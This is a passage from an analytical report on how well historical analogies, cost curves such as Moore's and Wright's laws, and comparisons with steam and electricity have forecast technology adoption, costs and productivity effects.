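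Averaging several older products helped more. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of each size from 1 to 22 older products and forecast from the average p and q of each set. The error fell as the sets grew, and most of the improvement came by the fifth or sixth product. Any one product's sales reflect one-off events such as a heavy launch campaign or a recession, and these partly cancel out in an average.

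Choosing analogues better would probably improve forecasts less than the 30% error for the best analogue in hindsight suggests. With 23 candidates, one will usually come fairly close by luck, even if its resemblance to the new product means nothing, so no rule for choosing in advance could be expected to match that error.

An error of 53% is also less impressive than it may sound. Suppose a product's sales rise in a straight line from almost nothing over ten years. Forecasting the ten-year average for every year, with no idea of the timing, would give an error of about 50% on this measure. That would require knowing the average in advance, but Goodwin and his co-authors' forecasts had a similar advantage.

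### What averaging could not fix

The advantage came from knowing the eventual market size, m, which the researchers estimated by fitting a Bass curve to the new product's own sales. No forecaster could have done this before launch, and the researchers acknowledge that it makes all their methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Even with m supplied, the forecasts were off by about half of average sales.

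Imitation (q) was also stronger among the newer products, so forecasts based on older products tended to err in the same direction, and averaging them can't remove a shared error. Goodwin and colleagues report that q rose by 0.485 between the two periods, but that figure applies to a product with no years of data. For a product with ten years of sales data, the average among the newer ones, their equation gives a q of about 0.36 for the older group and 0.65 for the newer. If p is 0.02, sales peak about 7.6 years after launch with the older group's q and about 5.2 years after launch with the newer group's.

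They suggest that the internet made word of mouth more powerful, and mention other researchers' explanation that prices of modern electronics fall faster. Nobody could have measured the change in 1995. A forecaster today could raise the borrowed q to allow for the trend, but the same three researchers knew of no study that had tried this when they reviewed the field in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (2014). The adjustment would also assume that q keeps rising at the same pace.

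Forecasters need analogues that are both recent and reliably estimated, but these needs conflict. An older product has a long sales record but comes from a different market, while a recent one has only a short record, which tends to inflate estimates of q.

The method is also biased towards success. The researchers dropped older products with fewer than five years of sales figures, which removes products that failed quickly. Lilien and colleagues warn that nearly all the available data describe successful innovations, so the method gives a favourable forecast for any new product. They recommend including a probability of failure, but add that little is known about how sales of failed products behave.

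### Choosing the category instead of the product

Forecasting from the average for a whole category, rather than from a single analogue, was the worst approach in the test. Published averages for consumer electronics had errors of 69% and 103%. They came from products that were older, on average, than the researchers' own 23, and the averages' q values were too low.

Goodwin and colleagues then examined published estimates for 54 products in five groups, from agricultural equipment to consumer electronics. After allowing for launch date, market size and the length of the record, they found no significant difference in p or q between the groups. Products may differ as much within a group as between groups, so knowing that a product is consumer electronics is little help in predicting how fast it will spread.

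Matching on detailed features has not solved the problem either. The regression in the table explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of q among the older products, but its forecasts were no better than a plain average of all 23. Albers describes a similar result from a German study of 20 consumer durables and telecommunication services, which predicted p and q from features such as whether a product saved time or could be bought as a gift. The model explained 85% of the variation in the data but did poorly out of sample.

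### Where similar cases did help

Some studies have found more value in similarity. *Forecasting with cue information* (Nikolopoulos, Goodwin and colleagues, 2007) found that averaging the nearest cases forecast better than linear regression. Ilonen and colleagues (2006) reached the same conclusion after grouping countries by similarity to estimate mobile phone use. But their data on the similar countries came from the same years they were predicting, so a forecaster could not have had it at the time. On new electronics, the two approaches forecast equally well.

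Stronger evidence comes from forecasts that combine analogues with a product's own first sales. Wright and Stern (2015), in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, started from 12 national launches, including a biscuit, a salad dressing and four prescription drugs. For each launch, they calculated the share of first-year buyers who had bought by each week, then averaged the shares across launches. The average was 31% by week 13, so a manager can forecast a new product's first-year buyers by multiplying the number who have bought by week 13 by a little over three.

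They tested this on 34 other drugs that were not included in the averages. The table gives the mean errors for forecasts made at week 13.

| Method | Error over the rest of the year | Error in the year-end total |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 25% | 41% |
| Best conventional model | 20% | 28% |
| Average of earlier launches | 12% | 26% |

This was a proper out-of-sample test, and the average beat a model re-estimated for every drug. It greatly improved forecasts of the path of sales through the year, but only slightly improved forecasts of the year-end total, which is what a manager would usually want. The forecasts also extend only nine months ahead and need 13 weeks of sales data, so they can't guide a decision made before launch.

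In their data, the conditions of the launch also mattered far more than the type of product. The 12 original launches were mostly groceries, but adding the 34 drugs would hardly have changed the averages. In small, tightly controlled test markets, however, 60% of the year's buyers had bought by week 13, about twice the share in national launches. A manager who used the test-market average for a national launch would forecast about half as many buyers as the national average implies.

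MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, averaged the curves of 25 technologies that were losing ground to newer ones. Forecasts from this pooled curve were about as accurate as those from the two best diffusion models, but over short horizons a straight line through the last three observations did as well or better.

More recently, *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (2024) predicted a company's profits from what had happened to companies with similar records. The forecasts were more accurate than those from standard methods one, two and three years ahead. They were also more accurate than professional analysts' forecasts at two and three years, but not at one. Slides on *Nearest Neighbor Earnings Forecasting* report that matching on just two years of past earnings and averaging about 80 similar cases worked best. But a product that hasn't launched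 has no record to match on, and few product databases contain 80 good matches.

Analogies can also help when experts have only their judgement to go on. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015) tested structured analogies, in which experts list comparable past cases and rate how similar each one is. For events such as conflicts and epidemics, this improved accuracy by a modest 5.1% on average over unaided judgement, which is a weak baseline.

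### Radical innovations

The 2013 test covered mostly new versions of familiar things, such as better televisions and players, for which good analogues should be easiest to find. For radical innovations, which many people would say include AI, Goodwin and colleagues think the chance of finding an older product with a similar pattern may be so low that forecasting by analogy is inadvisable. They also worry about timing, because studies of really new household products found that sales took an average of ten years to take off after launch, and the Bass curve has no such waiting period. Bass himself suggested not applying his model until adoption had reached 1–3% of its peak level. A forecaster who borrows p and q for a radical product must therefore predict separately when its growth will begin.

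## Are falling technology costs easier to predict than adoption?

Adoption forecasts depend on a ceiling on adoption that forecasters can't determine from early data. Costs have been easier to forecast, because many technologies get cheaper by a similar percentage each year for decades. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) put the price of a watt of solar panel capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. They also estimated the likely error of forecasts based on such records and tested that estimate on other technologies.

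### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally, for the claim that a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage a year:

$$p_t = p_0\,e^{\mu t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the cost in year $t$, and $\mu$ is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. If $\mu$ is −0.10, the natural log of the cost falls by 0.10 a year, which means the cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

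Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. It relates cost to cumulative output $x$, the number of units that manufacturers have made so far:

$$p = B\,x^{-\omega}$$

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by $2^{-\omega}$. For solar panels, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated $\omega$ at 0.38, so each doubling cut the cost by 23%.

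Under Moore's law, costs fall over time whatever anyone does, but if Wright's law describes a cause, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. The two laws are hard to tell apart in the data because, if cumulative output grows at a steady rate $r$, Wright's law becomes $p \propto e^{-\omega r t}$, which is Moore's law with $\mu = -\omega r$. Cumulative solar output grew by about 32% a year in log terms. With $\omega = 0.38$, Wright's law therefore gives a yearly fall in cost of 0.38 × 0.32, or 12%, the same as the fall that Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

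### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year the log cost changes by the trend $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$, whose standard deviation is $K$. The shocks are permanent, so if a silicon shortage raises the price this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. Each forecast $\tau$ years ahead started from the latest log cost and added $\tau$ times the average of the last $m$ yearly changes.

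Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, which adds $K^2\tau$ to the expected squared error. The estimate of the trend is also slightly off, and extending it for $\tau$ years magnifies the mistake, which adds $K^2\tau^2/m$. Together:

$$E[\text{error}^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

When $K$ also has to be estimated, a further factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$ enters, which is close to 1 for long records.

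Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by 10% a year in log terms, $K$ is 0.15, and the forecaster has 15 yearly changes to work with. The central forecast for ten years ahead is $e^{-1}$, or 37% of today's cost. The expected squared error is $0.15^2 \times (10 + 100/15) = 0.375$, so the standard deviation is 0.61 in log terms. About two thirds of outcomes should fall within one standard deviation of the central forecast, between $e^{-1.61}$ and $e^{-0.39}$, or 20% to 68% of today's cost.

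This range is too narrow. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. The effect of an unusually good or bad year tends to carry over into the next, so shocks cancel out less than the formula assumes. Farmer and Lafond added a term for this and set its strength at 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. The table applies both versions to the example.

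| Years ahead | Central forecast, % of today's cost | Range, simple formula | Range with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 78–106% | 78–106% |
| 5 | 61% | 41–89% | 37–101% |
| 10 | 37% | 20–68% | 16–83% |
| 20 | 14% | 5–38% | 3–54% |

Even for a technology with a steady record, then, a ten-year forecast has to allow for the cost falling by anywhere from a sixth to five sixths. Farmer and Lafond chose the spillover value after seeing the errors, but adjusting one number can do little to overfit thousands of forecasts. A bigger worry is that costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years, where the data are thinnest.

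### Which law forecasts better?

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasts to test six cost-forecasting formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining the two fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so poor that they dropped it from the comparison. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between the laws, so accuracy depends much more on the technology than on the law used.

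Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies. Wright's law was only slightly better, even though they gave it the actual future output, which no real forecaster would have. They attribute this to cumulative output being a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. By their formula, if yearly output grows by 10% on average and that growth varies by about 10 percentage points, the growth of the running total varies by only about 2, so forecasting from cumulative output is almost the same as forecasting from the date.

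Forecasts based on a time trend and on Wright's law, which ties costs to cumulative production, differ when output stops growing steadily. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the time trend continues. Under Wright's law, with installations slowing as the world replaces fossil fuels, they get $12 to $15. Anyone who uses Wright's law to forecast costs for a given date therefore needs an adoption forecast first.

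### The technologies that dropped out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose costs rose by 13% a year in log terms. The choice was reasonable because they wanted to study improving technologies, but it relied on each technology's whole record. Someone in 1960 who expected nuclear power to become cheap couldn't have known to leave it out. For several decades, American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

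Extrapolation might have worked for nuclear power once its costs were rising, but a reversal in the trend is harder to predict, as coal power shows. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reports that the cost of building an American coal plant fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Pollution controls explain at least part of the rise. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1970 would have had nearly 70 years of falling costs to draw on, and would have been wrong about the direction for the next 20. The long record would also have made the forecast look safer, because a large $m$ shrinks the second term in the error formula.

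Like the sales records used to forecast by analogy, the cost databases leave out technologies that failed early. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and output. Lafond and colleagues took most of their series from published experience curves, many from a 1972 consultants' book on chemicals, and warn of a strong sample bias. Way, Ives and colleagues (*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, 2022) say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture, for example, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

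The error ranges are therefore trustworthy mainly for technologies whose costs have already fallen steadily. In the worked example, it takes about nine years of data for the average yearly fall to reach twice its standard error. A forecaster who applies the method to a new technology before then is assuming that it will be among the minority that keep improving.

### Solar power as a forward test

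Farmer and Lafond also forecast solar panel prices beyond 2013, when their data ended. Their formula gives a central price of $0.30 a watt for 2023, in 2013 dollars, with a one-standard-deviation range of $0.15 to $0.62. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the typical cost in 2023 at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The central forecast was about 30% too high, while a forecast of no change from 2013 would have been 250% too high. The forecast was good, but its range was so wide that the actual cost was likely to fall within it.

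The result also depends on which price one uses. Chinese export prices fell to around $0.10 a watt in 2024, when manufacturers were selling at a loss. In 2013 dollars, that is about $0.07, which is below the one-standard-deviation range for that year but within the two-standard-deviation range. The median price of panels assembled in the United States was reported as $0.30 a watt (Casey, 2026, *‘Wait-and-see’ approach driving stability in US module prices, according to Anza*). Casey attributed a rise in US import prices to new tariffs (2026, *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%*). Prices can also diverge from costs without tariffs. Production costs in China rose in the third quarter of 2026, but buyers resisted paying more, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026).

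Other forecasts of solar costs were much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from the energy and climate models that governments use to plan policy. The average projection was for the cost of a solar system to fall by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and none was for a fall of as much as 6% a year. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, to about 20% of its 2010 level, compared with the 77% implied by the average projection. Many of the models included a minimum cost for solar, and the real cost later dropped below several of these minimums. How well costs can be predicted therefore depends on the method, and the simple trend did well partly because it left out modellers' judgement about when progress would have to stop.

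Forecasts of solar installations have a poor record. The main scenario in the International Energy Agency's 2010 outlook put world solar capacity at about 180 gigawatts in 2024. The world passed that level in early 2015 and had about ten times as much by the end of 2024. Later editions started from higher levels but again showed yearly installations staying roughly flat, while actual installations kept growing. The agency presents these as scenarios that follow from stated policies, not as forecasts, which is a fair defence of any one edition but a weaker one of repeated errors in the same direction.

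Extending the trend didn't work for installations either. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if solar kept growing at its past rate of 42.5% a year, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, which implies about 11% in 2025. The Energy Institute reported that solar supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity that year. Because electricity makes up about 40% of the world's energy, solar's share of energy was roughly 3.5%, about a third of what the trend implied. By contrast, Farmer and Lafond quoted an ambitious International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels would produce 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, and solar had already reached more than half that share by 2025.

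### Why cost forecasts have better error ranges

Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the past volatility of that technology's cost. After they also adjusted for the forecast horizon, errors from technologies as different as acrylic fibre and hard disks followed nearly the same distribution. The researchers could then test a single formula on thousands of hindcasts, and draw on what happened to the other technologies when forecasting the cost of solar panels.

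Adoption errors are harder to pool across technologies, because the largest one comes from the bend in the curve. Each technology's adoption curve bends only once, and the small ups and downs before the bend don't help predict when it will come. A cost can also keep halving for much longer than adoption can keep doubling. A technology that 0.1% of firms use can double its share just under ten times before every firm has it, whereas the price of solar panels halved about eleven times between 1956 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond acknowledged that they had no good error estimates for their extrapolation of solar growth and that output seems more likely than cost to depart from its trend. Forecasters usually calculate the range around a fitted adoption curve only from the scatter of past data, assuming the curve is the right one.

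Wind and solar adoption is hard to forecast because national data don't show where each country will level off. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that capacity has grown roughly exponentially across the world for 40 years, with no significant departure so far. But at current growth rates, wind and solar would supply all of the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then.

Costs can have a similar hidden limit, because a total cost can fall steadily for decades while one part of it stays the same. The slowdown becomes obvious only when that part makes up most of the total. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, but the cost of installing and connecting them has not fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer conclude that wind electricity will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Four years earlier, Way and colleagues, including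 Farmer, had written that they knew of no evidence for cost floors. They were criticising floors that modellers had simply assumed, whereas the floor for wind comes from measuring each part of the cost separately. It is still a forecast, because someone may find a cheaper way to install turbines.

### From a cheaper technology to an economic effect

Panels are only part of the cost of a solar farm. In 2023 they typically cost $260 per kilowatt, and everything else needed to build the farm cost $300 to $900. If the other costs are $600, halving the price of the panels makes the farm only 15% cheaper. The cost of the farm's electricity also depends on sunshine and interest rates, and the usual measure leaves out storage for the night. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents.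 The average across countries was still 9.7 cents in 2022, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer, though that average gives small, cloudy countries as much weight as large, sunny ones.

Savings also depend on how much people use the technology. Way and colleagues estimate that a rapid switch to clean energy would save the world about $12 trillion compared with keeping the present system, discounting future costs at 1.4% a year. They forecast the costs of solar, wind and batteries with the tested method, but they wrote the three adoption paths themselves, so the error ranges around the savings don't cover other paths.

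The same arithmetic applies outside energy. If a company spends 1% of its budget on a service and the price halves, it saves 0.5% of its budget. For a larger effect, the company must use much more of the service or find new uses for it, and past prices don't show whether it will. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year for nearly four decades. An economist who had forecast that fall perfectly would still have needed a separate theory of when computers would make offices and factories more productive.

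## Did comparisons with steam and electricity predict the effect of computers?

In the 1980s American companies were buying ever cheaper computers, yet productivity was growing at less than half its post-war rate. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In a 1990 article, Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, argued that the gains from computers were probably delayed, since factories had needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors. Productivity growth then doubled in the mid-1990s, and his article became the best-known attempt to forecast a technology's economic effect from history. But his comparison did not show when the upturn would come, how large it would be, or that it would end within a decade.

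### What makes a technology general-purpose

David's argument became part of the theory of general-purpose technologies. A technology usually counts as general-purpose if it is widely used, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. These three criteria come from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, and Jovanovic and Rousseau used them to compare electricity with information technology.

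The last criterion helps explain why the effects can be slow. A better motor makes it worthwhile to design new machine tools, and more machine tools make it worthwhile to improve the motor. But neither motor makers nor toolmakers collect all the benefit their work brings to the other, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected both to invest too little and too late.

Whether a technology meets the criteria also affects how long it should raise growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. The bulb made workplaces more productive as it spread, but it stopped adding directly to growth once every workplace had one. The dynamo led to new products and new ways of organising factories, each of which temporarily raised productivity growth. Overlapping rises like these can keep growth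 high for much longer.

### How factories adopted electric motors

In a factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts connected the machines to the shafts, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath them. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains that the whole system turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop the entire factory.

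Factories first electrified by replacing the steam engine with a motor and leaving everything else the same. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. This saved little in a large factory, where steam power was still cheaper in 1891. Later, manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft, so they could switch off the groups they weren't using. Finally, they put a separate motor on each machine, which was called unit drive.

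Unit drive made the largest gains possible because machines no longer had to stand near a shaft. Managers could arrange them in the order of the work. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafting and could have a single floor. But to get all these gains, a company had to redesign its factory, and often build a new one, which made little sense while the old one still ran well.

Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899 and 11% in 1904, but did not supply more than half until the 1920s, according to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. In Devine's figures, manufacturing output per hour rose about 1% a year from 1909 to 1919 and more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the following decade.

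Electricity probably didn't cause all of this. Total factor productivity growth in manufacturing, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, rose from 0.5% to 5.3% a year. David and the economic historian Gavin Wright found that this growth sped up most in the industries that adopted unit drive most widely. They estimated that unit drive accounted for 2.4 percentage points, or half of the increase. Industries that were improving for other reasons may also have been quicker to electrify.

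Local conditions also affected the delay. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and finds that electrification brought large gains, yet many owners didn't adopt it. It points to poor access to finance and power supplies as obstacles. Neither is a property of electric motors, so there is no reason to expect a later technology to face them for the same number of years.

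### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a measurement explanation for the delay. When a company adopts a new technology, its employees spend time redesigning procedures and learning new skills. National statistics count those hours but mostly don't count the resulting investment as output. Measured productivity therefore falls below the true figure at first and later rises faster than it, so a graph of the error looks like a J.

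Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning how the work is done. They then return to their jobs, and the new methods raise everyone's output by 8%.

| | Sales | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| During the redesign | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
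| Afterwards | $10.8 million | $108,000 | $108,000 |

The statistics show a 10% fall and then a 20% rise, when the actual change was a single rise of 8%. For total factor productivity in a whole economy, the error is roughly

$$g_{\text{measured}} \approx g_{\text{true}} + s_U\,g_U - s_I\,g_I$$

Here $g_I$ is the growth of the uncounted investment and $g_U$ is the growth of the stock of know-how it builds. The weights are the investment ($s_I$) and the income from the stock ($s_U$), each divided by measured output. Early on, companies increase the investment quickly and have little know-how to earn from, so the last term dominates and measured growth is too low. Later the investment levels off while the stock keeps growing, and measured growth is too high.

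Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated the uncounted investment from share prices, treating part of the market value of companies that buy computers as a sign of hidden know-how. They found that by the end of 2017, total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than official figures showed. The estimate assumes that investors valued the companies correctly. The method could also mistake monopoly profits or excessive optimism for know-how, since they raise share prices too.

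The J-curve explains how growth can be slow despite an important technology, but it can't be used to identify one in advance. A company that redesigns its work around a useless technology has the same early fall in measured productivity. The theory also doesn't predict how long the low part of the curve lasts. In 2017, decades after companies began buying computers, the gap was 15.9%, which meant that most of the supposed overshoot hadn't appeared.

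### How Paul David's forecast turned out

When David returned to his argument in 2000, economists had three main explanations for the missing gains: statisticians might be mismeasuring output, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the change might need more time. David had favoured the third since 1989, but he thought there was some truth in all of them. He showed that the shift towards services, whose output is hard to measure, explained only about 12% of the slowdown in labour productivity.

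He also argued that the computer's general usefulness had held back the gains from it, a problem that had no parallel in electricity. In the 1970s, manufacturers had sold machines designed for specific jobs, such as word processing. Personal computers replaced these machines because they could do many jobs, but employees then spent time choosing formats, fixing faults and learning new versions of software.

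David called himself a cautious optimist. He thought total factor productivity might well rise strongly, but he said such changes usually took "decades, rather than years," and warned that success was not guaranteed. He did not say when the rise would come or how large it would be. The table shows growth in American labour productivity, or output per hour, in business outside farming. The figure for 1950–1972 follows from his paper, and the others are rounded from official statistics.

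| Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1950–1972 | 3.1% |
| 1973–1995 | about 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | about 3% |
| 2005–2019 | about 1.5% |
| 2019–2025 | about 2% |

David's comparison with electricity correctly forecast that productivity growth would speed up. For the decade after 1995, it beat the simple assumption, made in 1990, that the slow growth of the previous 15 years would continue. Growth in that decade was twice as fast, but the simple assumption was accurate for 2005 to 2019. The slowdown began around 2004, so the 2008 financial crisis can't have started it. The comparison gave no reason to expect the boom to end so soon, because American manufacturing productivity grew fast for decades after 1919.

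To get a date from the comparison, he would have had to decide which moment in the history of computers matched which moment in the history of electricity. The table uses four possible matches. In each, the resulting date is the computer date plus the number of years from the matching electricity date to 1919, when the surge in factory productivity began.

| Starting point | Electricity | Computers | Implied start of the boom |
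|---|---|---|---|
| First working machine | 1831 | 1945 | 2033 |
| First commercial supply | 1881 | 1951 | 1989 |
| Start of the technology's "era" | 1894 | 1971 | 1996 |
| Similar extent of use, as David judged it | 1900 | about 1988 | about 2007 |

The prediction in the third row is almost exactly right, but its starting dates come from *General purpose technologies* (Jovanovic 2005), which was published ten years after the boom started. The last row uses David's own judgement that the American economy of the late 1980s had computerised about as far as its factories had electrified by 1900. This puts the start of the boom at a time when productivity growth had already slowed.

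Comparisons with the past also didn't help people recognise the boom once it had begun. David's paper of January 2000 still described the return of faster growth as too recent to interpret. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had concluded by 1996 that productivity was already rising. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, recalls that Greenspan distrusted official figures that showed almost no improvement while companies were investing heavily in computers, so he looked at data for individual industries and asked executives what they were seeing. Later revisions to the statistics supported him. Daly runs the San Francisco branch of the Federal Reserve and is describing a success of her own institution, but the revisions are publicly recorded. Greenspan's evidence was about what was happening in 1996, so it could have shown either that computers were succeeding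 or that they were failing.

### Robert Gordon and the case for slow growth

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, used the comparison with electricity to reach the opposite conclusion. In 2000, near the height of the boom, he argued that computers and the internet didn't measure up to the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, and that the boom owed much to the business cycle and to the computer industry itself. His argument looked wrong until 2004, because productivity grew by more than 3% a year through the recession of 2001 and the slow recovery, but it looked right afterward.

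His broader argument, as Kishtainy summarises it, is that electric light and running water were "low-hanging fruit" and that few such inventions are left. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he forecast that American labour productivity would grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040, and output per person by 0.8%. Output per person grew by about 1.7% a year from 2015 to 2024. For his forecast to come true, growth would have to drop to about 0.3% a year for the remaining 16 years.

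Jovanovic and Rousseau erred in the other direction. In 2002 they argued that growth would be higher in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. American output per person grew by about 2.4% a year then and by 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2024. For the half-century to match the earlier rate, it would have to grow by about 3.4% a year from 2024 to 2050.

Both forecasts can still come true, but so far growth has been about twice what Gordon expected and about half what Jovanovic and Rousseau expected. All three compared information technology with electricity, but Gordon looked at how much each invention had changed daily life and work, while Jovanovic and Rousseau looked at how the technologies spread and how fast their prices fell. Electricity had spread faster and more evenly across industries, but the price of information technology fell much faster. Forecasters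 can't learn from the history of electricity which of these comparisons matters more.

### Steam, electricity and computers in numbers

Economists can use growth accounting, which splits an economy's growth by source, to compare the sizes of these effects. A new technology can contribute in three ways. Companies use more of the new equipment, the industries that make or run it become more productive, and its users may gain more than the equipment itself explains, for example by reorganising their work. Economists call this last gain a spillover.

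Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, calculated how much three technologies contributed to economic growth. For example, British railway capital grew by 17.5% a year from 1830 to 1860 and earned about 0.9% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.16 percentage points of growth a year. Railway productivity also grew by 3.5% a year, and railways made up 1.4% of output, which adds another 0.05 points.

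| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth, percentage points a year | Share of growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.008 | 4% |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.012 | 2% |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| | 1919–1929 (part of the above) | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computers and communications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 | 30% |
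| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 | 55% |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

Steam contributed almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, and most of its effect after that came from railways. In 1830 Britain had only about 160,000 horsepower of steam engines, and water power was still cheaper for most users. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) put steam's peak contribution about a century after James Watt's engine of 1769. A forecaster in 1990 who compared computers with steam would have expected a much smaller and later effect than computers had.

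Electricity and computers differ mainly in where the gains came from. Spillovers made up about 0.7 points of electricity's 0.98-point contribution in the 1920s, which fits the story of the redesigned factories. Crafts included no spillovers for computers, because researchers hadn't found reliable evidence of them. The computers' contribution came from enormous growth in equipment and rapid progress in making chips and computers. Productivity growth elsewhere in the economy rose from 0.51 points a year in 1974–1995 to 1.13 in 1996–2000. Reorganisation probably caused some of that rise, but nobody had established how much.

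His figures are also evidence against the idea that the gains from computers arrived late. Computers and communications equipment were already adding 0.69 points a year between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added in any period in his table and slightly more than electricity's average for 1899–1929. If so, the disappointing growth of the 1970s and 1980s had other causes, and Solow's puzzle arose because economists expected too much too soon. There would then have been little delay for David's comparison to explain, and its success in 1995 would be partly luck.

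The figures for computers are somewhat too high for a fair comparison. Statisticians adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality, but no such prices exist for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimated that the adjustment added nearly 0.2 points before 1995. Without it, computers would be about level with electricity and far ahead of steam. His method also counts everything the new equipment produced, without subtracting what companies would have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

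Electricity's effect varied by country too. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. It finds that the spread of electric power brought no general boost to productivity and that gains varied widely. The surge that David used as his model was largely American, so an economist who used British factories as the analogue would have had much less reason for optimism.

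### Does the category help with forecasting?

Comparing computers with steam and electricity assumes that all three are the same kind of technology. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested whether electricity was a general-purpose technology, using patents that large American companies obtained in the 1920s. They reasoned that a general-purpose invention should influence many fields, so later patents from many industries should cite it. Electrical patents received fewer citations than patents in other fields, and from a narrower range of industries, so Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity didn't qualify as a general-purpose technology.

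Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply that citations are a poor measure of how much one technology depends on another. The inventor of a vacuum cleaner has no legal reason to cite the discovery of electric power, and many changes in factory layout were never patented. The data also left out computers and communications. These objections are convincing. Other researchers have used patents to argue that gene splicing and nanotechnology are general-purpose, so patent evidence has counted against electricity and in favour of two technologies with far smaller economic effects. Petralia (2018) calls the evidence inconclusive and suggests that either no technology meets the theory's criteria or the measures are unsuitable.

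The economic historian Alexander Field made a more basic criticism in 2011. He pointed out that an invention with one purpose, such as the cotton gin, can transform an economy, while one with many purposes, such as the felt-tip pen, may hardly matter. He also doubted that the histories of steam, electricity and computers are alike enough to belong in one category. Bekar and colleagues answer that the felt-tip pen does not meet their definition because it has close substitutes, and that their theory never denied the importance of the cotton gin. They compare the category with "monopoly," a concept economists find useful although no two monopolies are alike.

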